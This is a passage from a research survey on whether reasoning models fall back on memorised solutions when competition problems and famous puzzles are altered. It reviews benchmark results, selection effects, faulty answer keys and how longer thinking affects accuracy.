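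The open models did attempt the problems, but Qwen3 solved none when the letters of two problems alternated. Difficulty reading the text may explain this more than difficulty with the mathematics, because scrambling breaks up familiar tokens. Golikov and colleagues also stopped every answer at about 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. On one kind of scrambling, Nemotron wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit. Gemini also had trouble with some scrambling, solving 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran back and forth along the columns.

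Accuracy can fall much further on single problems. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) list examples from olympiad-level problems that they altered for a competition. GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% on another when the text contained typing errors, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 70% to 20% on a third after an expert edited it without changing the answer.

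The team chose these cases to show that its alterations can mislead strong models, so they don't show the average loss in accuracy. The round percentages suggest about ten attempts per version. If so, a gap as large as Gemini's, six successes against three, would appear more than a third of the time even if the alteration made no difference.

### When the usual method fails

Unlike these alterations, some of the small edits in *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) require a new method of solution. Twelve doctoral students made two variants of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of American high-school competition problems. Each variant has a different answer from the original. The original method still works on the "simple" variant but fails on the "hard" one.

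In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the solver must find the probability that the three sit next to each other. There are 120 possible groups and ten of them sit together, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the solver must find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit together, but now with the second presenter in the middle. That is true of a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36.

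Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from 2024, solved this variant in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and gave the original problem's answer, 1/12.

The table shows accuracy on all 279 problems. The models reasoned in steps but could not run code. The first three are reasoning models.

| Model | Original | Method still works | Method fails | Drop from original to "method fails" |
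|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (December 2024) | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 14.3 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 25.8 |

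The paper's abstract gives accuracy drops of 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but those are relative to accuracy on the simple variants.

The reasoning models lost almost nothing when the original method still worked and about 15 points when it failed. Chance can't explain a drop that large, since a calculation like the earlier one gives a margin of error of about 6.5 points on o1-preview's 15.4-point loss. The two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash suggest that training a model to reason reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

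However, the hard variants are designed to be more difficult than the original problems. They have higher-degree polynomials, numbers too large for trial and error, or no convenient symmetry, so the drop in accuracy overstates how often habit causes a model to fail.

Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by reading 20 of o1-mini's errors. They attributed 40% to memorisation, meaning the model ignored a changed condition or applied the old method without checking that it still fitted. If that share held for all 60 hard variants that o1-mini got wrong, memorisation would account for 24 of them, or about 9 points of accuracy. Because they read only 20 errors, that count could plausibly range from 13 to 37.

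One of these errors is hard to explain by the difficulty of the altered problem. The original problem asked for all whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and the variant asked for only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini found the solutions, 10 and 13, but gave both as its answer instead of only 10.

Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt helped models solve some hard variants but made them fail others they had previously solved. In the large commercial models, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Some answers would have changed on any second attempt, but the result fits the idea that a familiar solution can mislead as well as help.

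### The same plan in a new setting

Many alterations go further than changing the numbers but don't require a new method. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) altered 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for North American undergraduates. They renamed each problem's variables in four ways without changing the answer. They also had a language model rewrite each problem with a different setting and answer, so that the overall plan of the proof still works.

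A 1938 problem asks for the shape of a buoy with two cones that gives the greatest volume for a fixed surface area. One altered version misleadingly renames the volume "surfacearea". Another replaces the two cones with a single cone of half the height and changes which surfaces count toward the area. The solver still writes down the formulas for volume and surface area, eliminates a variable and differentiates.

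The table compares accuracy on the original problems with accuracy under the most damaging renaming and on the rewrites. All five models are from 2025, and all but GPT-4.1 are reasoning models.

| Model | Original | Worst renaming | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.8% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| o4-mini | 41.5% | 38.3% | 29.1% |
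| GPT-4.1 | 24.9% | 21.2% | 14.8% |

The reasoning models lost three to six percentage points at worst when variables were renamed, and 12 to 15 when problems were given new settings. Hao and colleagues later gave 100 of the problems to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model with open weights. It lost 12 points when meaningless strings replaced the variable names and 24 points when the problems had new settings. Of the 76 problems with usable answers to both the original and the new-setting version, it solved 24 only in the original and 6 only in the new version.

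An altered problem can differ in difficulty from the original even when the same plan solves both, as the buoy problem shows. In the original, the best ratio of height to radius is a simple expression, 2√5/5. In the altered version, it is the solution of a cubic equation, about 1.552.

Hao and colleagues had another language model compare the difficulty of each original problem and its rewrite, without access to the tested models' results. It rated 537 pairs equally difficult and 487 rewrites harder. Averaged over the 18 models in the main study, accuracy fell by 10.0 percentage points on all problems but by only 3.4 on the pairs rated equally difficult. The models were also less accurate on the originals in those pairs (21%, compared with 28% on all originals), so they had less accuracy to lose. As a share of original accuracy, the loss was 35% overall and 16% on those pairs. Extra difficulty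 therefore seems to explain between half and two-thirds of the average loss, if the difficulty ratings are correct.

The remaining loss is larger than the loss from any kind of renaming on the same problems, which was at most 2.0 points. Models may have seen some of the original problems in training, so the loss doesn't necessarily mean that they fail to transfer a plan.

### Problems with no answer

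An alteration can also remove the answer. Golsefid included questions that a model should refuse or challenge. All four models did so for more than 90% of questions with missing information. But o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini did so for only 7 to 8% of questions with an impossible premise, and usually calculated a number for the rest. Štefánik and colleagues list a similar case, in which Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 100% on a problem to 10% on a version with no solution.

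Whether a model should reason from an impossible premise depends on what the questioner wants. In tests of belief bias, reasoning from a false premise is correct, but Golsefid marked it as a failure. A model given a word problem about something impossible has to guess whether to accept the premise, so the low scores may partly reflect a reasonable guess.

### Which gaps have closed?

The table groups the main results for reasoning models by whether the alteration changes the right answer. Accuracy drops are in points, except those for scrambled text, which are the percentages Golikov and colleagues report.

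| Right answer | Alteration | Model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Irrelevant clause in a school problem | o1-preview | 15.3 |
| Same | Irrelevant sentences in a school problem | o4-mini | 1.4 |
| Same | New story for a school problem | GPT-5, medium effort | 2.6 |
| Same | Renamed variables in a Putnam problem | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 |
| Same | Renamed variables in a Putnam problem | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.8 |
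| Same | Scrambled text of an AIME problem | GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Same | Scrambled text of an AIME problem | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Different | New numbers in a school problem | GPT-5, medium effort | 1.3 |
| Different | Small edit to a MATH problem, method still works | o1-preview | 0.0 |
| Different | Small edit to a MATH problem, method fails | o1-preview | 15.4 |
| Different | New setting for a Putnam problem | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 |
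| Different | New setting for a Putnam problem | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.7 |

The leading commercial models now lose little accuracy on altered problems that keep the same answer, except when Claude refuses to respond. Open models still lose more, at least when the text is scrambled or the variable names are meaningless. When the alteration changes the answer, the size of the drop depends on what else changes. New numbers in an easy problem barely lower accuracy, even though a memorised answer would be wrong. The large drops occur when the model has to notice that a method no longer applies or adapt it to a different setting.

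These tests do not establish that the best current models still have this weakness. The scrambled-text test included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but MATH-Perturb and the Putnam study did not. The reasoning models that lost about 15 points on MATH-Perturb date from 2024, and none of the tests covers a model released in the second half of 2026.

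## Do reasoning models notice when a famous puzzle has been changed?

Reasoning models lost the most accuracy on altered mathematics problems that were also harder than the originals, so it is difficult to tell how much of the loss came from repeating familiar solutions and how much from the added difficulty. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a famous puzzle so that it becomes easy. A model that reads the new version carefully should do better on it than on the original, while one that recalls the old solution should do worse. In tests from 2025, reasoning models usually did worse, though the strongest of them lost much less accuracy than most ordinary models. It isn't clear that thinking explains this advantage, because switching it on made several models worse at the easy versions.

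### One digit in a puzzle about chameleons

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made a well-known puzzle easy by changing one digit. In the original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. If every chameleon were maroon, there would be no purple or yellow ones, and the difference between those two colours would be zero. A difference can reach zero only if it starts as a multiple of three, and here the differences start at 2, 2 and 4. The same argument rules out the other two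 colours.

Changing 13 to 15 makes the answer an obvious yes. There are then as many purple chameleons as yellow ones, so they can pair off, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon.

OpenAI's o1 (December 2024 version) correctly answered yes, but it still used the old method. It calculated a remainder that no meeting can change, found that an all-maroon island would have the same remainder, and concluded that the chameleons could all become maroon. That argument has a gap, because a matching remainder is necessary for that outcome but doesn't guarantee it. o1 never mentioned pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons.

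Malek and colleagues made 97 such pairs from puzzles that are common on the internet and called the easy versions "unpuzzles". Four people graded the answers.

| Model | Version from | Thinking | Original | Unpuzzle | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
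| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Off | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Yes | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | No | 68.0% | 34.0% | 34.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 63.9% | 27.8% | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | No | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | No | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | No | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |

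The gaps stated in the paper's text, 9.1 points for o3 and 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, are smaller than the gaps between its own scores. Because there are only 97 puzzles, o3's drop of 13.4 points has a margin of error of about 11 points.

Most of the errors seem to come from recalling the original puzzle. o1 got 39 unpuzzles wrong. Of those answers, 32 contained assumptions or steps from the original puzzle, and 22 of those 32 reproduced the original solution almost completely. GPT-4o got 78 wrong, of which 63 contained such assumptions or steps and 31 reproduced the original solution almost completely. Malek and colleagues left o3 and R1 out of this count because those models often gave only a final answer, but their wrong answers were also usually the original puzzle's answer.

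One of o1's errors involved the Linda problem, a famous test of reasoning about probability. The original problem describes Linda as an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, but it can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The unpuzzle says in the description that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The second option is correct because the description already states it. o1 chose bank teller, explaining that two conditions together can never be more probable than one of them, although neither option combined two conditions.

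Another puzzle has 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third toggles every third one, and so on, which leaves ten lockers open. The unpuzzle stops after the second person, so 50 are open. A Gemini model answered ten both times.

### The same easy puzzle in other words

A model might fail an unpuzzle because it can't solve the easy problem, or because the wording leads it to recall the original puzzle's solution. To test which, Malek and colleagues took 64 unpuzzles with simple answers and had language models rewrite them in a new setting. The chameleon puzzle, for example, still has the obvious answer yes, but is now about 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

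| Model | Original | Unpuzzle | Reworded unpuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

Every model scored higher after the rewording, by 5 to 19 points. This is good evidence that resemblance to the famous puzzle causes some of the errors, though perhaps not all. o1 lost 27 points on the unpuzzles and regained only 9 when they were reworded. Either the new versions still resembled the originals closely enough to mislead o1, or some of the "obvious" answers weren't obvious.

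o3 shows no drop at all in this table, but that result is doubtful. In the first test, o3 got only 12 of the 97 originals wrong. A score of 73% on 64 of them would mean about 17 wrong answers, which is impossible if both tables describe the same answers and grading. The smaller test was suitable for automatic grading, which may have been stricter, or the models may have answered again. If the first set of grades is right, o3 scored at least 81% on these 64 originals and did lose accuracy on the unpuzzles.

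### Keeping the puzzles that models fail

The unpuzzles are not a fair sample of easy puzzles. Their writers had instructions to check that large models still gave the old solution or answer, and to try a different change if the models didn't. This excluded puzzles that the models handled well.

Building a test set from the puzzles a model failed can make a rare failure look common. Suppose two models each fail one changed puzzle in five, but never the same one. If the test writers keep only the puzzles the first model failed, that model will score close to zero on the finished set and the second will score close to 100%. Neither score measures how often changed puzzles fool the model, and the difference between the scores doesn't show which model is better.

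Some of the advantage of newer models could come from this kind of selection. The paper doesn't list the models that the writers checked against, but older models were more likely to be among them. The failures are still real, since o1 did apply the rule about two conditions to a question without any. But because of the selection, o1's 59.8% is a poor estimate of how often it would solve changed puzzles that weren't chosen for their difficulty.

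The rewording test has the opposite selection effect. Either o1 or a Gemini Flash model reworded each puzzle and then had to solve its own version. If it answered incorrectly, it had to reword the puzzle again. The test therefore compares unpuzzles that models had failed with reworded versions that a model had solved, so some improvement would be likely even if wording made no difference.

### Thinking on and off in the same model

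*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests the same model with thinking switched on and off, which none of the comparisons above does. It uses a set of 164 problems called ReasoningTrap.

Eighty of the problems are changed logic puzzles, in a subset called PuzzleTrivial. In one, a car park with infinitely many spaces is only partly full, and the attendant has to make room for a new car. In the classic version, a hotel is full and every guest has to move up one room, but here the driver can take an empty space. In another, the task is to measure three gallons with a choice of jugs, one of which holds exactly three gallons.

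The other 84 problems, called ConditionedMath, come from mathematics competitions. GPT-4o-mini took 90 AIME problems and 130 problems from the hardest level of MATH and wrote five variants of each, adding an unusual condition that changed the solution. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the variants and filtered out those that were invalid, unsolvable or too close to the original. A person with mathematical training then reviewed the rest. Of the 1,100 variants, only 34 from AIME and 50 from MATH remained.

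The table shows plain accuracy. Each of the first four rows compares one model with thinking off and on. Each of the last two compares an ordinary model with a reasoning model from the same family. The models are from 2025, except Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, which are from 2024.

| Model or pair | Puzzles, without thinking | Puzzles, with | AIME variants, without | AIME variants, with | MATH variants, without | MATH variants, with |
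|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% | 53.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% | 47.1% | 30.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% | 49.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 40.9% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% | 39.7% | 47.0% | 38.0% |

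On the puzzles, thinking lowered the accuracy of the two Qwen3 models and Claude by 20 to 31 points but did not change Gemini's. QwQ-32B scored eight points higher than its base model, and R1's accuracy was within the margin of error of V3's. On the mathematics variants, only the Qwen3 models had large drops in accuracy. All the models were told to reason step by step, so "without thinking" here means with a prompted chain of thought, and the comparison is between short and long reasoning.

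Jang and colleagues also compared ChatGPT-4o with two different models, o3-mini and o4-mini. o4-mini looked especially weak, scoring 26.5% on the MATH variants against ChatGPT-4o's 38.0%. But its scores on the mathematics variants are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for o4-mini at low reasoning effort. At medium effort, it scored 37.5% on the MATH variants, almost the same as ChatGPT-4o.

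### Understanding the question and then dropping a condition

A model can fail a changed puzzle by missing the change or by seeing it and solving the old puzzle anyway. Jang and colleagues wanted to measure the second kind of failure, which they call reasoning rigidity. They therefore calculated accuracy only over attempts in which the model appeared to have understood the question:

$$\text{conditional accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct attempts that show understanding}}{\text{all attempts that show understanding}}$$

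GPT-4o-mini judged understanding by reading the first 15 paragraphs of a model's reasoning and looking for steps similar to those in the reference solution.

With thinking on, Qwen3-235B passed this check in 97% of its attempts at the puzzles, but it answered only 38% of those passing attempts correctly. With thinking off, it passed in 86% of attempts and answered 74% of those correctly. If the judge was right, the model usually read the puzzle correctly near the start of its long reasoning and abandoned that reading later.

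A drawback of the measure is that it removes any benefit thinking brings by helping a model understand the question. QwQ-32B passed the check in 98% of its attempts and Qwen2.5-32B in only 73%. This explains why QwQ was eight points better in plain accuracy but two points worse in conditional accuracy. The main claim that reasoning models mostly do worse than their base models relies on the conditional figure. The check also depends on seeing the reasoning, and o4-mini passed it in only 40% of its attempts at the puzzles, possibly because OpenAI doesn't show users the full chain of thought.

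The same problem affects Jang and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning may make rigidity worse. They compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions that other teams had trained to reason. In plain accuracy on the AIME variants, two trained versions of the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) scored 34% and 38%, compared with 25% for the ordinary model. Sky-T1, a trained 32-billion-parameter version, scored 52%, compared with 46% for the ordinary model. A trained 14-billion-parameter version scored 29%, compared with 49% for the ordinary model, but its developers had trained it to check the steps of solutions, not to solve problems.

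To follow the reasoning over time, Jang and colleagues calculated what they call a contamination ratio. They split the reasoning into paragraphs and used a text-comparison model to see whether each paragraph was closer in meaning to the original problem's solution or to the variant's:

$$\text{contamination ratio} = \frac{\text{paragraphs closer to the original solution}}{\text{all paragraphs}}$$

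The ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution, so 12 out of 20 gives 60%. Conditional accuracy hardly changed while the ratio was below about 40%, but fell sharply above that. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the ratio rose as the reasoning went on. Ordinary models showed no consistent trend. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a paragraph that describes the old method in order to reject it would probably count as contaminated.

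Jang and colleagues sorted the failures they read into three patterns:

- **Interpretation overload.** The model keeps looking for other meanings of a plain statement. One puzzle is based on the Fibonacci problem about breeding rabbits, but says that the rabbits are permanently infertile. The population therefore never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be temporarily infertile and calculated the usual Fibonacci numbers.
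- **Input distrust.** The model decides that the question contains a typing or translation error. In a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, the prompt stated that this was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Partial instruction attention.** The model uses only some of the conditions, typically the later or more prominent ones.

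*When Thinking Fails* (Li et al., 2025) gives some independent support for the last pattern. It found that written reasoning often draws a model's attention away from the words that state an instruction.

### A limit on thinking

If a model understands a changed problem early but loses track of the change later, stopping it early should help. Jang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B with both the changed and the original problems. When the model's thinking reached a token limit, they inserted a sentence saying that time was short and that it had to answer from what it had so far. Where the table lists two limits, the first is for AIME and the second for MATH.

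| Limit on thinking (tokens) | AIME variants | AIME originals | MATH variants | MATH originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 51.5% | 28.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| 6,000 / 4,000 | 39.7% | 50.0% | 36.0% | 76.5% |
| 10,000 / 6,000 | 36.0% | 57.4% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| No added limit | 29.6% | 72.8% | 30.6% | 85.5% |

The shortest limit raised accuracy on the AIME variants by 22 percentage points and lowered it on the originals by 44. This fits the idea that extra reasoning helps the model with hard problems but lets it slip back to the original version of easy ones. A short limit is a poor general remedy because, on an equal mix of AIME originals and variants, the model would get 40% right with the shortest limit and 51% with no added limit.

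The result comes from one model and only 34 AIME problems. With o4-mini, by contrast, raising reasoning effort from low to medium improved accuracy from 19% to 25% on the AIME variants and from 26.5% to 37.5% on the MATH variants. Raising it to high changed little further.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The drops on ConditionedMath are suspiciously large. Without an added limit, Qwen3-32B scored 43 points lower on the AIME variants than on the originals, and 55 points lower on the MATH variants. The first reasoning models lost only about 15 points on MATH-Perturb, even though its problems were deliberately changed to make the usual method fail.

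Part of the explanation is that some of the reference answers are wrong. The paper prints six sample mathematics variants, and three of them have a faulty answer or no proper answer:

- One asks for every real number x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The answer key gives 3 and −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3.
- Another uses each whole number from 1 to 9 once, as the letters *a* to *i*, with the first six letters taking six consecutive numbers. It asks for the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*)/*ghi*. The key's solution uses the numbers 2 to 7 and gets 2/72, or 1/36. Using 1 to 6 gives a smaller value, because 1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4 = 6 and 7 × 8 × 9 = 504, and 6/504 is 1/84.
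- The third asks for the least value of *a* + *b*, where the only condition on *b* is that it is greater than 1. No least value exists, because *b* can always be a little closer to 1.

Six samples are too few to estimate how many of the 84 answers are faulty. If the share is close to half, it would help to explain why no model in the main comparison scored above 54% on either group of variants. Faulty answers may also lower the scores of models that think more carefully, because a solver that checks the denominator would lose marks, while one that repeats the mistake about −1 could get full marks.

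In *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) later removed near-duplicates and items with ambiguous or badly defined answers from the set, leaving 52 of the 84 mathematics variants and 33 of the 80 puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model from July 2025 that always thinks, solved 73% of the remaining puzzles. The much larger Qwen3-32B had solved 37% of the full set with thinking on. The puzzles and models both differ, so the higher score could come from removing the flawed items, from better training, or both. Still, the result shows that a small model can think at length and solve most of these puzzles. Two distillations of DeepSeek-R1 solved only 40% and 28%.

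The mathematics variants remained hard for the small Qwen3 model after the cleaning. The model scored 57% on them, compared with 95% on 77 problems from MATH-Perturb and 76% on the 2024 AIME. The variants are supposed to be simpler than AIME problems, so either the unusual conditions confuse the model badly or the answer key still contains errors.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Malek and colleagues concluded that thinking models do better on unpuzzles, while Jang and colleagues concluded that they mostly do worse on changed problems. The scores conflict less than these conclusions do.

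The advantage that Malek and colleagues found for reasoning models comes from comparing different models, such as o3 and GPT-4o. o3 is newer and differs from GPT-4o in much more than thinking. Their closest match is between Gemini 2.0 Flash and its thinking version, which scored 67% and 66% on the 64 originals. But on the unpuzzles, the ordinary version scored 53% and the thinking version only 36%. The gap was even larger on the reworded unpuzzles, at 70% to 48%, so recall of the famous wording is unlikely to be the only cause. A Gemini Flash model may also have had an unfair advantage on the reworded unpuzzles, because it rewrote some of them and kept the ones it could solve.

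On MATH-Perturb, the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than the non-thinking version when the usual method failed. The difference in difficulty may explain the reversal. Long reasoning helps a model find the new method that a harder variant requires, but an easy variant needs very little reasoning, so a model that keeps reasoning has more chances to return to the problem it remembers.

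Jang and colleagues' comparisons of models with thinking on and off are better evidence about thinking, but their 80 puzzles come from only ten basic ideas, about eight puzzles each. If thinking changes how a model treats one idea, all eight answers may change together, so three ideas could account for Qwen3-235B's loss of 27 points. They also built the puzzles on earlier collections of easy problems that language models get wrong, so here too past failures influenced the choice of items.

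Some of the questions are strange enough that a reader might reasonably suspect a mistake. In one variant that Jang and colleagues show, two runners race once, one wins, and the question asks for the probability that the winner won exactly one race out of one. The answer is 1, but anyone sent this question by a colleague would probably ask whether some text was missing. Jang and colleagues accept that suspecting an error isn't wrong in itself. They added instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution" to puzzles with several plausible answers, which helps with ambiguity but less with apparent typos.

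Charitable correction doesn't explain every failure, because a model has little reason to assume the user meant the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt explicitly says the problem is not the Tower of Hanoi. Thinking seems to have made some models of early 2025, especially Qwen3, more likely to replace a simple question with a familiar one. Gemini 2.5 Flash and QwQ-32B show that training a model to reason doesn't always have this effect.

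### Phantom Recall and later tests

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) has the same weakness in its comparisons. Its 149 variants change numbers, conditions or other details in 25 well-known puzzles so that the old answer no longer fits. The paper reports near-perfect accuracy on the originals. The table gives the accuracy of three pairs of commercial models on the variants, as judged by three people.

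| Labelled "thinking" | Accuracy | Labelled "non-thinking" | Accuracy | Only the first was right | Only the second was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% | GPT-4o | 29.5% | 48 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | 33 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% | 37 | 25 |

Each row compares two different models, so the table can't isolate the effect of thinking. The difference between the Claude models may also be due to chance. If both were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 37 to 25 would occur about one time in six. A small ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 50% of the variants right, far better than GPT-4o and slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may be because smaller models remember the famous puzzles less well, but the small models were also scored by an automatic grader, which may have been more lenient.

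One variant is a clear test of recall. In the classic riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The answer is the lions, because they will have starved. The variant changes three years to three days. A model still chose the lions and said they would be dead or extremely weak. Lions can survive three days without food, so this reasoning is wrong whichever room is safest.

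Other variants are harder to defend. In a classic puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the probability that at least two collide is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the expected answer is zero because they all go the same way. GPT, Gemini and Claude models answered 3/4. One explained that it had interpreted the phrase as picking a direction at random. This is a sensible way to read a confused sentence, since nobody can pick randomly from one option. But the grading rules required graders to compare each answer only with the reference answer, even if another answer was plausible.

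Newer models still make these errors, but the gap between models has widened. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on questions that looked like riddles but contained no trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that there was no trick, while each of the other eight looked for one more than a third of the time.

Models can also fail trick questions that aren't based on a famous puzzle. They averaged 40% on the questions in *BrainBench* (2026) that leave a physical requirement unstated. For example, walking to a nearby place is usually sensible, but not when the purpose is to have a car washed, because the car has to be there. The usual answer comes from everyday experience rather than a remembered puzzle, so these errors resemble belief bias as much as recall.

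*TuringSpace* (November 2026) is the most recent study of how a wrong first idea survives in a model's reasoning. It tests models on interactive on-screen puzzles like those websites use to block bots. Among the models whose full reasoning can be read, those that worked out the correct solution usually went back to their first, wrong idea. In 36 attempts, a model reached the correct solution, or most of it, with supporting evidence, and then rejected it. In 89% of those attempts, it relied on an assumption about how such puzzles usually work that nothing on the screen supported. In 86%, it also claimed to have seen something that wasn't there.

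## Does thinking longer reduce the errors or add to them?

Longer thinking can reduce errors or add to them, depending on the task. Time limits made people more belief-biased, which suggests that extra thinking should help, but Qwen3-32B solved more of the altered competition problems when researchers cut its thinking short. In experiments that varied how long a model thinks, extra thinking mostly helped or made no difference when the question included a plain instruction to depart from a habit. It added errors on some very easy questions that came with distracting or familiar-looking material.

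### Two ways to vary the length

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They tested nine reasoning models from the first half of 2025, including three Claude models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways.

In the budget test, the researchers told each Claude or open model how many tokens to think for, such as 1,024 or 4,096, and instructed it to use them all. For a budget of zero, they switched thinking off. OpenAI's models had low, medium and high effort settings instead. Models followed the budgets only loosely, so the researchers plotted average accuracy at each budget against the average length of what the model actually wrote.

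In the ranking test, the prompt mentioned no budget. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers ranked the five answers from shortest to longest. They then compared accuracy across the five ranks. Each rank contains one answer to every question, so the longest answers don't come from harder questions than the shortest ones.

The ranking test shows only a correlation, because the model determines how long each answer is. A model that makes a mistake may write more as it tries to resolve the resulting contradictions, so the error may cause the length. In the budget test, the researchers set the budget, so a difference in accuracy must come from the budget or the instruction that goes with it. An instruction to use every token could itself push a model to look for complications, so Gema and colleagues also told models that they did not need to use the whole budget. The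 Claude models still did worse with longer thinking on the study's simplest task, which is described below.

The ranking and budget tests can give opposite results. For example, one task used logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who has which job or sits in which position. In the ranking test, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. In the budget test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini became more accurate with larger budgets, and most of the others showed no clear trend. The longest answers in the ranking test often contained repeated second-guessing, so many of them were probably long because the model was already having trouble with the puzzle.

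### Counting to two

The simplest task starts with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have, which is always two. Gema and colleagues inserted one to five distracting items in between. These were mathematical statements, for instance about probabilities, in 2,500 questions and snippets of Python code in another 2,500.

With the mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) scored nearly 100% when it thought little or not at all. Its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning got longer, in both the budget test and the ranking test. With Python code, it fell to about 80% in the budget test, where the other two Claude models also declined.

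OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) stayed close to 100% accuracy on the mathematical version, perhaps partly because it wrote much shorter reasoning. On the Python version, its accuracy improved with more effort but remained below Opus 4's, even after Opus 4's declined.

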